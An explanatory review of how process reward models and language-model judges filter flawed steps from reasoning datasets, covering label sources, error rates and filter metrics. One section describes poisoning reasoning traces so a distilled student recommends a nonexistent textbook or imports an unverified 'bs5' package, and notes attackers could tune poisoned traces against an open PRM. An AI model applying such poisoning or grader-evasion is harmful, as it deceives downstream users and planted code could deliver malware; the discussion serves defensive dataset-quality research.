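# Process reward models and language-model judges as filters for reasoning datasets

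## Why check the steps of a reasoning trace and not only its answer?

A reasoning dataset pairs questions with step-by-step solutions written by a language model, and developers use it to train other models. Some of the solutions are wrong, so developers usually filter them before training, most often by checking only the final answer. Process reward models and language-model judges are automatic graders that can also check the steps.

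A record in a reasoning dataset has three parts, which *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) writes as (q, c, r): a query, a chain of thought and a response. The query might be a contest problem. The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is everything the model wrote on its way to an answer, including false starts, and the response contains the final answer. Traces can be very long. *Learning to Reason* (2025) collected solutions to the same 300,000 mathematics problems from two models. Responses averaged about 15,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for DeepSeek-R1 and about 3,500 for gpt-oss-120b. Graders therefore work on smaller units called steps, usually paragraphs.

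Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output, in this case reasoning traces. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student to assign a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's text. This trains the student to imitate wrong steps in a trace as much as right ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1* that errors in fine-tuning data can propagate into the model's behaviour.

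The practice spread quickly after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025. According to *OpenThoughts* (2025), models of that generation made long traces visible to users, and DeepSeek published strong small models distilled from R1. Many open projects then tried to do the same. The popular public datasets that Chaudhari and colleagues list range from 1,000 to 5.7 million records. Users download one of them, OpenThoughts-114k, about 76,000 times a month.

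### What an answer check does

*Open R1* (2025) is a good example of the standard procedure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had DeepSeek-R1 attempt 400,000 mathematics problems, mostly twice each, producing 800,000 traces. A program called Math-Verify then extracted each final answer and compared it with the known one. At least one answer matched for 55% of the problems.

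Rule-based matching rejects some good solutions, for instance when the answer is right but in a format that the program cannot parse. Hugging Face therefore gave some of the rejected problems to a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and recovered 28,000 of them. The model was told to "Focus ONLY on comparing the final mathematical answer", so it did not check any reasoning.

Other projects do much the same. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek kept only correct responses when it collected the 600,000 reasoning samples for R1's own fine-tuning. For code, *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes running each program against test cases and removing those that failed.

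Answer checks are popular because they are easy to run and have a more reliable basis than a grader's opinion. But they need a correct reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for AI systems, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. The larger limitation is that an answer check does not examine the steps before the final answer.

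### Right answers from wrong steps

The most careful count of the errors missed by checking only the answer comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. The researchers discarded any solution on which no three agreed.

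In one record, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets cos 28°. The correct n is 152. The annotators marked the step with the false identity but did not grade the later steps, because a valid deduction from a false premise is hard to call right or wrong. This is why the task in most work on the subject is to find the *first* error.

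An answer check would reject that solution because its answer is wrong, but it would keep a flawed solution whose answer is right. Zheng and colleagues sampled 200 solutions with correct final answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 500 for each of three harder sets. On GSM8K, 3.5% of these solutions contained a process error, meaning a wrong or unjustified step. The figure was 18.8% on MATH, which has competition problems. On the two sets with largely Olympiad-level problems, it was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. An answer check would therefore have kept 259 flawed solutions out of 500 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

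The solutions behind these figures came from 2024 Qwen and Llama models, which are far weaker than current ones, and averaged only five to nine steps. The definition of an error is strict and includes missing justifications that affect a solution's validity, as well as miscalculations and invalid deductions. The annotation process also discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge. For every model that Zheng and colleagues used, the share of right-answer solutions that contained errors rose with the difficulty of the problems, and this trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

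On Olympiad problems, early reasoning models often reached the right answer through flawed solutions. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025), former Olympiad medallists and people with doctoral-level training graded model solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. When OpenAI's o3-mini got the answer right, 14.3% of its solutions were fully correct. Typical faults were generalising from a few examples and citing theorems that do not exist. These problems ask for a proof, though, and a model can often guess the answer without one.

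Stronger models make fewer reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers, but they still make some. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. This standard was more lenient than ProcessBench's because it did not count unsupported but plausible claims as errors. In 22 of the 24 solutions, the error did not undermine the conclusion: eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were later repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested result. The other two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of these questions asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the *amplitude*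 falls, when the frequency actually falls because of the added mass.

Whether a filter should remove the other 22 traces depends on what the developer wants the student to learn. A trace that includes a mistake and its correction may be a good lesson in self-correction, but a false side remark teaches the student something false even if the trace's final answer is correct.

The clearest evidence against relying on answers alone comes from medicine, where the answer is often a single letter but the explanation contains many factual claims. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical traces from a DeepSeek teacher. The student's accuracy on exam questions, measured by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its steps that a language-model judge marked as factually wrong also rose,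 from 30.6% to 50.3%. Even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so checking answers would do little to keep false steps out of training data made from the student's traces. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but a clinical expert who read 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after distillation (40.7%) than before (27.4%).

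None of this proves that removing flawed traces produces a better student. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces with wrong final answers can improve mathematical reasoning, sometimes more than training on correct solutions written by people. Many of these traces contain sound intermediate steps. The argument for checking steps is that checking only the answer leaves errors in the data, but how much those errors harm the student has to be measured separately.

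### Two kinds of grader

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on solutions with a label on each step, and it learns to give each step of a new solution either a verdict or a numerical score. To use the scores as verdicts, a developer picks a threshold and treats any step below it as wrong. The labels may come from people or from a cheaper procedure that estimates how often a solution reaches the right answer from a given step. Given the figures above, that procedure has an obvious weakness because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model can reach the right answer from a bad step.

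A judge, which some papers call a "critic model", is a general language model instructed to find errors. It needs no special training. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the prompt for ProcessBench. The judge receives the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and must return the number of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. The prompt also determines what counts as a flaw. For example, the prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists random guessing and skipped steps as flaws, and states that a solution can be flawed even when its answer is correct. Unlike a plain PRM, a judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

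### Accidental errors and planted content

The errors discussed so far are accidental. A developer who downloads a public dataset may also worry that someone has tampered with it. A poisoned trace is one that an attacker has altered so that a model trained on it picks up unwanted behaviour.

Older attacks of this kind mostly combined a trigger phrase with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer, so an answer check had a fair chance of catching them. Chaudhari and colleagues built an attack that changes only the text of the trace and leaves the question, the correct answer and the core logic intact. In one version, the attacker has a language model add references to a nonexistent textbook to solutions of organic chemistry problems. A student model trained on the result recommends the book when a user asks what to read. In another version, traces about programming steer the student towards importing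 an unverified package, "bs5", instead of the legitimate "bs4". An attacker could use the unverified package to deliver malicious code.

A grader built to find mistakes may find little to flag in such a trace. A PRM for mathematics is trained on labels for whether steps are valid, and a plug for a textbook is not an invalid deduction. A judge instructed to find the first error in the chemistry can correctly report that there is none. Poisoned traces can also contain errors. Chaudhari and colleagues planted a plainly false claim, that only benzene-like structures are aromatic, which a grader with enough knowledge of chemistry could flag. But an attacker, unlike someone making an honest mistake, can run an open PRM on a draft and rewrite the passages that score badly. Good results on honest mistakes therefore don't show that graders catch poisoned traces in practice, which needs separate tests.

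The two problems also differ in scale, which greatly affects how useful a filter is. Process errors can affect a large share of a dataset, while Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned about 1% of theirs.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter makes a *false accept* when it keeps a flawed or poisoned trace, and a *false reject* when it discards a sound one. The *base rate* is the share of traces that are bad before any filtering. The table uses made-up counts for 10,000 traces with a base rate of 20%.

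| | Discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces | 1,600 | 400 (false accepts) | 2,000 |
| Sound traces | 800 (false rejects) | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

*Recall*, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of flawed traces that the filter discards, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of discarded traces that are flawed, here 1,600 of 2,400, or 67%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of sound traces that the filter discards, here 10%. Papers that treat "flawed" as the positive result call this the false positive rate, and its complement, 90%, is the specificity.

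If the bad traces are poisoned ones and make up only 1% of the corpus, the same filter, with the same recall and false-reject rate, discards 80 of the 100 poisoned traces and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Precision falls to about 7%, which means that more than nine in ten of the discarded traces are sound. The other 20 poisoned traces remain in the corpus.

High recall alone is easy to get, since a filter that discards everything has perfect recall. One of the eight graders that Yeadon and colleagues tested came close to doing so. It flagged 94.5% of all solutions and caught 97.2% of the flawed ones, but it cleared fewer than 8% of the sound ones. Researchers therefore tend to report measures that punish this behaviour. Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Zheng and colleagues use what they call an F1 score. It is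 the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on flawed solutions (where the grader has to name the right step) and b on sound ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This differs from the more familiar F1, which combines precision and recall. If either accuracy is zero, so is the score.

A check of the final answer alone can score well overall and still miss the errors that step-level checking is meant to catch. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how such a check would perform on their 237 solutions, 107 of which contained an error. It would catch all 83 solutions with a wrong answer and raise no false alarms, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than any of their eight graders achieved without seeing the reference answer. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

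## How is a process reward model trained, and what do its labels teach it?

A PRM usually starts as a language model that is already good at mathematics, and it learns to give high scores to whatever steps are labeled good. Training methods differ little between projects, but the labels differ a lot, and they largely determine which errors the trained PRM will miss.

### From language model to grader

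*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a language model for mathematics. They split each solution into steps at its blank lines and labelled each step 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A language model's final layer, called its "head", turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. The team replaced this layer with a small head that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict each step's label at the step's last token.

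The training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If step t has the label yₜ and the model gives it a score rₜ between 0 and 1, the loss for a solution is

L = −Σ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

The loss is small when the score is close to the label and grows steeply as the two move far apart. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the label is 1, and 2.30 if the label is 0. A wrong label therefore adds the most loss when the model was confident and right.

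Some developers keep the language model's original output head. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict a single label token after each step. The step's score is the probability of the "good" token.

With either head, the model processes text from left to right, so the score for a step depends only on the problem and the text up to that point. One pass over a solution produces all its scores. But a later step cannot change an earlier step's score, even if it exposes or repairs a mistake in that step.

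### PRM800K: labels from people

Lightman and colleagues also produced PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. An earlier set of human labels, from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), has 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

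Before the main phase, each labeller had to grade 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed more test questions into the work and removed labellers whose labelling got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

Labellers gave each step one of three labels. A *positive* step is correct and reasonable, and makes progress towards the solution. A *neutral* step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. Any other step is *negative*. In practice, labellers also used "neutral" for doubtful cases, such as a step that was subtly misleading or a poor idea that was technically valid.

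Most later work uses two classes and counts neutral steps as good. Lightman and colleagues did the same after finding that the choice hardly mattered when picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a test set of graded solutions to school problems, also groups positive and neutral steps together, as steps from which the correct answer is still attainable. Counting neutral steps as good may matter more when filtering training data, because it teaches a PRM to pass pointless sentences and some misleading ones.

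Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling each solution at the first negative step. They wanted a fair comparison with a model trained only on whether the final answer was right, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the PRM an extra advantage. Stopping early also kept the cost down. Because the training data contain no steps after a mistake, the labels provide no direct basis for the scores a PRM gives to such steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the whole training task as predicting the position of the first wrong step, from 1 to T + 1 in a solution of T steps, where T + 1 means there is no error.

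For PRM800K, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, because each was sure to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. In smaller experiments, they estimated that this selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. But it also means that PRM800K has few solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, which an answer check would not catch.

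### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second language model, the "completer". They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut the solution off after the step, had the completer finish it N times, and compared each final answer with the known one. If K of the N continuations are right, the step's two possible labels are

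hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = K / N

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

The table applies the method to the cosine problem described earlier, with made-up counts.

| Step | Is it right? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
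| The cosine repeats every 360° | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| cos 208° = cos(−28°), from a false identity | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Valid, but builds on the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third step, a false identity with a missing minus sign, gets a hard label of 1 because one of the eight continuations from it restored the sign. The first 0 goes to the fourth step, a true statement about cosines. A PRM trained on these labels learns to accept the error and reject the valid step after it.

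A correct step can also be labelled incorrect, because all eight continuations may fail if the rest of the problem is hard. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. That chance is the same for a correct step in a hard problem and an incorrect step that the completer occasionally repairs, so the label can't distinguish between them. With 32 continuations the chance rises to 97%, which makes both steps more likely to be labelled correct.

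Wang and colleagues saw signs of this effect when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels from their best completer were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, but accuracy fell as they added more. They attributed the drop to wrong steps being labelled correct.

The labels are much worse on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps across seven Qwen models used as completers. Larger models did not help. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63% agreement, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 67%.

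The reason may be that a better completer replaces one kind of label error with another. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) ran four completers on ProcessBench and compared the first error marked by the Monte Carlo labels with the one marked by experts. On questions that a completer could rarely solve, the labels tended to mark the error too early, because the completer failed even from sound steps. With a stronger Qwen model, the labels often marked the error too late on questions that the model usually solved, because it could recover from the mistake.

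*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports higher agreement on step labels for code. Human reviewers changed only 46 of 450 labels, about 10%. But they were correcting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

The mistakes carry over into the trained PRM. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solution to a base-3 subtraction problem correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 40 out of 100, after giving the previous step more than 90. In another solution, the same PRM gave 89 to a step that treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime.

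### Correct steps and promising steps

Zhang and colleagues trace these problems to confusing whether a step is correct with how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. Correctness depends only on the step and what came before it, while the likelihood also depends on the model that continues the solution. Monte Carlo labels measure the likelihood, so a PRM trained on them becomes something close to a *value model*, which is a model that predicts this likelihood.

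Using a limited number of continuations adds a separate source of error. If the true chance of success is 0.5, a soft label based on eight continuations will be off by at least 0.25 about 29% of the time. More continuations reduce this error, but however many are used, the label still estimates the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct.

A value model is useful for choosing among several attempts at a problem whose answer is unknown, but much less useful on a corpus that has already passed an answer check, because every remaining trace is known to reach the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that some PRMs score solutions mainly by their endings. For four of the open PRMs they examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer.

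### Four sources of labels compared

To measure how much the labels matter, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. The first set was the published Math-Shepherd data. For the second and third, they labelled 860,000 of their own solutions, once by the Monte Carlo method and once with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The fourth was PRM800K. The F1 score is the ProcessBench measure defined earlier, averaged here over the four problem sets and written as a percentage. The last two columns show the two accuracies used to calculate F1 for OlympiadBench.

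| Source of labels | Average F1 | Flawed solutions with the first error found | Sound solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo) | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge labels | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| PRM800K (people) | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

PRM800K gave the best result although it was the smallest of the four sets and covered only MATH problems. The second and third rows best isolate the effect of the labels because they use the same solutions with different labels. The other rows also differ in which model wrote the solutions and which problems they cover, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

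For someone building a filter, the OlympiadBench columns matter more than the average. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels found the first error in only one in eight flawed solutions and wrongly flagged more than half of the sound ones. The PRM trained on judge labels rarely flagged a sound solution but missed or misplaced three-quarters of the errors.

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues instead used the PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions and checked the final answers. The PRM trained on their Monte Carlo labels came first, with 65.9% of its chosen answers correct, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on PRM800K. The gap is small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions did better than either, at 66.2%. Still, a developer who chose a PRM by this popular test could end up with one that is poor at finding wrong steps.

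The labels make the most difference on solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Of the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data identified the error in about three, and the PRM trained on PRM800K identified it in about 73.

### Keeping only labels that agree

Monte Carlo labels and judge labels go wrong for different reasons, which suggests using each to check the other. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both labels marked the same step as the first error, or neither marked an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this *consensus filter*. A PRM trained on the filtered set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

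The team then applied the filter to a larger set of 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million, and trained the PRMs that it released. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter one reached 78.3. The judge that helped filter the labels scored 61.2 on the same test, although it was ten times the size of the smaller PRM. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the smaller PRM identified the error in 145.

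The two methods can agree on a wrong label. If the judge accepts a plausible but wrong step and the completer still reaches the right answer, both methods label the step correct, and the PRM learns to do the same. The filter probably also removes many solutions to hard problems, where the methods disagree most, so the PRM may have fewer of them to train on.

*Athena* (2025) uses the same idea with two completers, one weak and one strong, and keeps a step only if both give it the same label. This should remove correct steps from which only the weak model fails to reach the right answer, and wrong steps from which only the strong model still reaches it.

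Zhang and colleagues also compared hard and soft labels after filtering, and hard labels did substantially better. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which makes them harder to distinguish from incorrect steps. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label made the results worse.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems that combine text and images, seems to conflict with that result. It finds that steps with a positive label but a very low success rate act like mislabelled wrong steps and harm training, often because the few successful continuations corrected the mistake. The two results are compatible if such steps are best left out, since relabelling them all as wrong would mislabel the correct ones.

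### Training on noisy labels

Other researchers in 2025 and 2026 accept that many labels are wrong and try to limit the damage. Xie and colleagues do this in two stages. They first have a language model check whether each successful continuation succeeded by correcting the step under test. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the cosine example, the single success from the false identity would no longer count, and the hard label would correctly become 0.

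In the second stage, they train a PRM on the corrected labels and have it rescore its own training data. They replace a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a set threshold, then retrain and repeat, lowering the threshold each time (0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). The method assumes that a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction, so the first stage has to remove many of the label errors. Otherwise, the PRM could reinforce its own mistakes.

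The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. On OlympiadBench, almost all of the gain came from finding more errors. The PRM located the first error in 35.8% of flawed solutions, up from 12.6%, but the share of error-free solutions it accepted stayed at about 60%. A filter built on this PRM would still discard about two in five error-free solutions to such problems.

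Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability instead. They measure how often the completer solves the question from scratch, divide the soft label by that rate, and cap the result at 1. They apply this correction to the two steps before the apparent first error, where misplaced labels are most common, and keep hard labels for earlier steps. If the completer solves the cosine problem seven times in eight, the false identity's label drops from 1 to 0.14 and the sound step before it gets 0.86.

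A PRM trained on 197,000 solutions labelled by small models reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Its average was higher because it found more errors, but it would make a worse filter for hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it wrongly flagged 52% of sound solutions, compared with 13% for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

A third approach has the PRM report how far its score can be trusted. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train on the count of successes, K out of N, and not on the ratio K/N. Their PRM produces two numbers for each step: the expected chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is confident. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a probability, and the training rewards distributions that make the observed count likely.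 The standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

A step with μ = 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.2 if κ is 3 and 0.04 if κ is 99. A filter could keep or drop the steps with a small standard deviation and send the rest to a more expensive grader. Li and colleagues tested a different use, choosing among 16 solutions to each visual mathematics problem, and improved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model. The ability to detect wrong steps stayed about the same, as one would expect. The method accounts for the randomness of a small sample, but it still predicts whether a solution will succeed rather than whether the step is correct.

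A PRM can also be trained without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains one only on whether each final answer is right, assuming that a solution is correct exactly when all its steps are. Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps break this assumption. As the researchers added a larger share of these solutions to the training data, the PRM tended to get worse at finding errors, although they describe the method as robust at the levels they tested.

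### Errors in labels from judges and proof checkers

Judge labels avoid the confusion between correct and promising steps, but they depend heavily on the judge's prompt. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, the prompt defined each type of step and included the correct answer. When the researchers removed both, the judge confirmed only 7% of the solutions it had previously labelled correct, down from 83%.

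High overall agreement can also hide weak labels on the steps that matter. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents and then answer questions. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels. A second check used a stronger model and measured kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. For those, the judge had to decide whether the text added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether it was correct.

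Software such as Lean can verify a mathematical proof with certainty once the proof is written in a formal language. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates ordinary written proofs into Lean to label their steps, but a sound step can be labelled incorrect because its translation is faulty. In a blind check of the unfiltered data, Claude Opus 5 found an error in only 27 of 47 proofs that the procedure had labelled incorrect. The researchers also sorted the failures by type. In the types that concern translation, the model judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, so a developer can remove many of the bad labels by filtering out those types.

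### Labels for traces that correct themselves

Most of the datasets described so far consist of short solutions, in which a mistake usually invalidates everything after it. Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and recover, so labeling only up to the first error leaves much of a long trace unlabeled. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three open PRMs on solutions with correct final answers. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those that made a mistake and corrected it. For a Math-Shepherd PRM, the figures were 79% and 27%.

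Yang and colleagues therefore label every step, using two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on the mistake is also wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. A reasoning model judges the steps by these rules. The PRM trained on its labels had a standard F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.83 on individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best existing PRM. The test may favour the new PRM somewhat, because another reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, helped to label the test set.

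Monte Carlo labels suit these traces badly because a completer that habitually corrects itself will often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, the hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. The method also takes a lot of computing at this length, with about a million steps requiring roughly 23,040 A100 GPU hours to label.

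## How does a general language model grade reasoning steps?

A judge gets its grading criteria from the prompt, whereas a PRM learns them from step labels, so rewording the prompt can change the judge's verdicts considerably.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's task usually takes one of three forms. The table shows each form applied to the first four steps of the cosine solution. The third step relies on a false identity, and the fourth follows validly from the third.

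| Task | Correct output | Reference answer in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first wrong step | 2 (counting from 0) | No, in ProcessBench |
| Mark every step as right or wrong | yes, yes, no, no | In some versions |
| Grade the whole trace | incorrect | In some versions |

ProcessBench made it standard to ask the judge for the number of the first wrong step. The judge gets no reference solution, although Zheng and colleagues gave reference solutions to their human annotators because even people with doctoral-level training hesitated without them. A single step number is easy to score, but it doesn't show whether the trace later corrected the mistake.

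*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical prompt for marking every step, taken from Hard2Verify, a set of competition proofs with step labels. The judge receives the problem and the numbered steps, and returns its reasons and a list of yes-or-no verdicts. Any step that builds on an earlier error counts as incorrect, which is why the fourth cosine step gets a "no". If the judge returns too many or too few verdicts, a program cannot match them to the steps. The version in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) therefore states the number of steps and requires exactly one verdict for each.

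Some prompts have the judge assess more than whether a step is correct. In *PRISM* (2026), the judge scores each step +1, −1, or 0, where 0 means correct but trivial, and adds a note of at most 12 words. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), the judge gives a validity score and a redundancy score, each between −1 and 1. The prompt has versions with and without the correct final answer.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the judge the correct answer and has it sort steps into five categories: reversion, error, redundant, mechanical and useful. A "reversion" is a step that needlessly abandons correct reasoning. A mistake counts as an "error" only if the trace does not explicitly correct it. These categories suit long traces that backtrack, and a filter that removed only "errors" would keep examples of self-correction.

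To grade a whole trace, the judge in *AgentV-RL* (2026) receives the problem, the solution and the expected answer, then writes a short check followed by a true or false verdict. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a list of useful steps and typical mistakes for the problem, and the judge reports which of them occur in the solution and where.

A developer can also turn a verdict into a number. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), the judge ends its reply with "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect. If the model's raw scores for these two tokens are ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, the trace's score is

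s = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

Giving the model reference material helps slightly. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), adding a reference proof or a grading rubric to the prompt improved results by 2–3%. Providing only the final answer probably helps less when the solutions have already passed an answer check.

### Writing out the check first

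A language model produces one token at a time, so a judge that gives its verdict immediately has to detect any error while computing a single token. A judge that writes out its reasoning first can redo a calculation or test a claim on an example and base its verdict on the result.

Zheng and colleagues show this happening on the cosine problem. The judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, works through several identities without reaching a conclusion. It then tries an angle of 30°, finds that cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, and correctly reports the step as the first error.

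Researchers soon began to train graders to write an analysis before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes one model that answers "Yes" or "No" directly and another that first writes a rationale. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit most clearly in *GenPRM*, where they trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, the model that gave only a verdict on each step reached an average F1 of 60.0, while the one that first wrote an analysis and ran a short program to test the step reached 75.2.

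Most of the gain came from the written analysis. When the researchers took a vote over eight runs, a model trained only to write analyses scored 78.8, one trained only to write and run programs scored 69.6, and one trained to do both scored 80.5.

Long checks introduce failures of their own. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted reasoning models to grade steps without extra training. Some replies contained no usable verdict because the model solved the problem from scratch, used the wrong format, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, most accurate checks were shorter than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered between 7,000 and 8,000. Changing a few words of the instruction sometimes moved the F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

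### Repeated runs and votes

A judge can give different verdicts on the same trace, because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random. Developers therefore often run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, as Zheng and colleagues did with eight runs of each open model. They can also average the probability of "Yes" over the runs. Khalifa and colleagues note that this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 in a single run, so averaging gives a finer score.

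Majority voting works badly when most readings miss the error. Suppose a judge detects a subtle mistake in 30% of its readings. Over five independent readings, a majority will flag the proof only 16% of the time, but at least one will flag it 83% of the time. Rejecting a proof after a single flag, however, produces more false alarms. If each reading wrongly flags a sound proof 5% of the time, at least one of the five will flag it 23% of the time.

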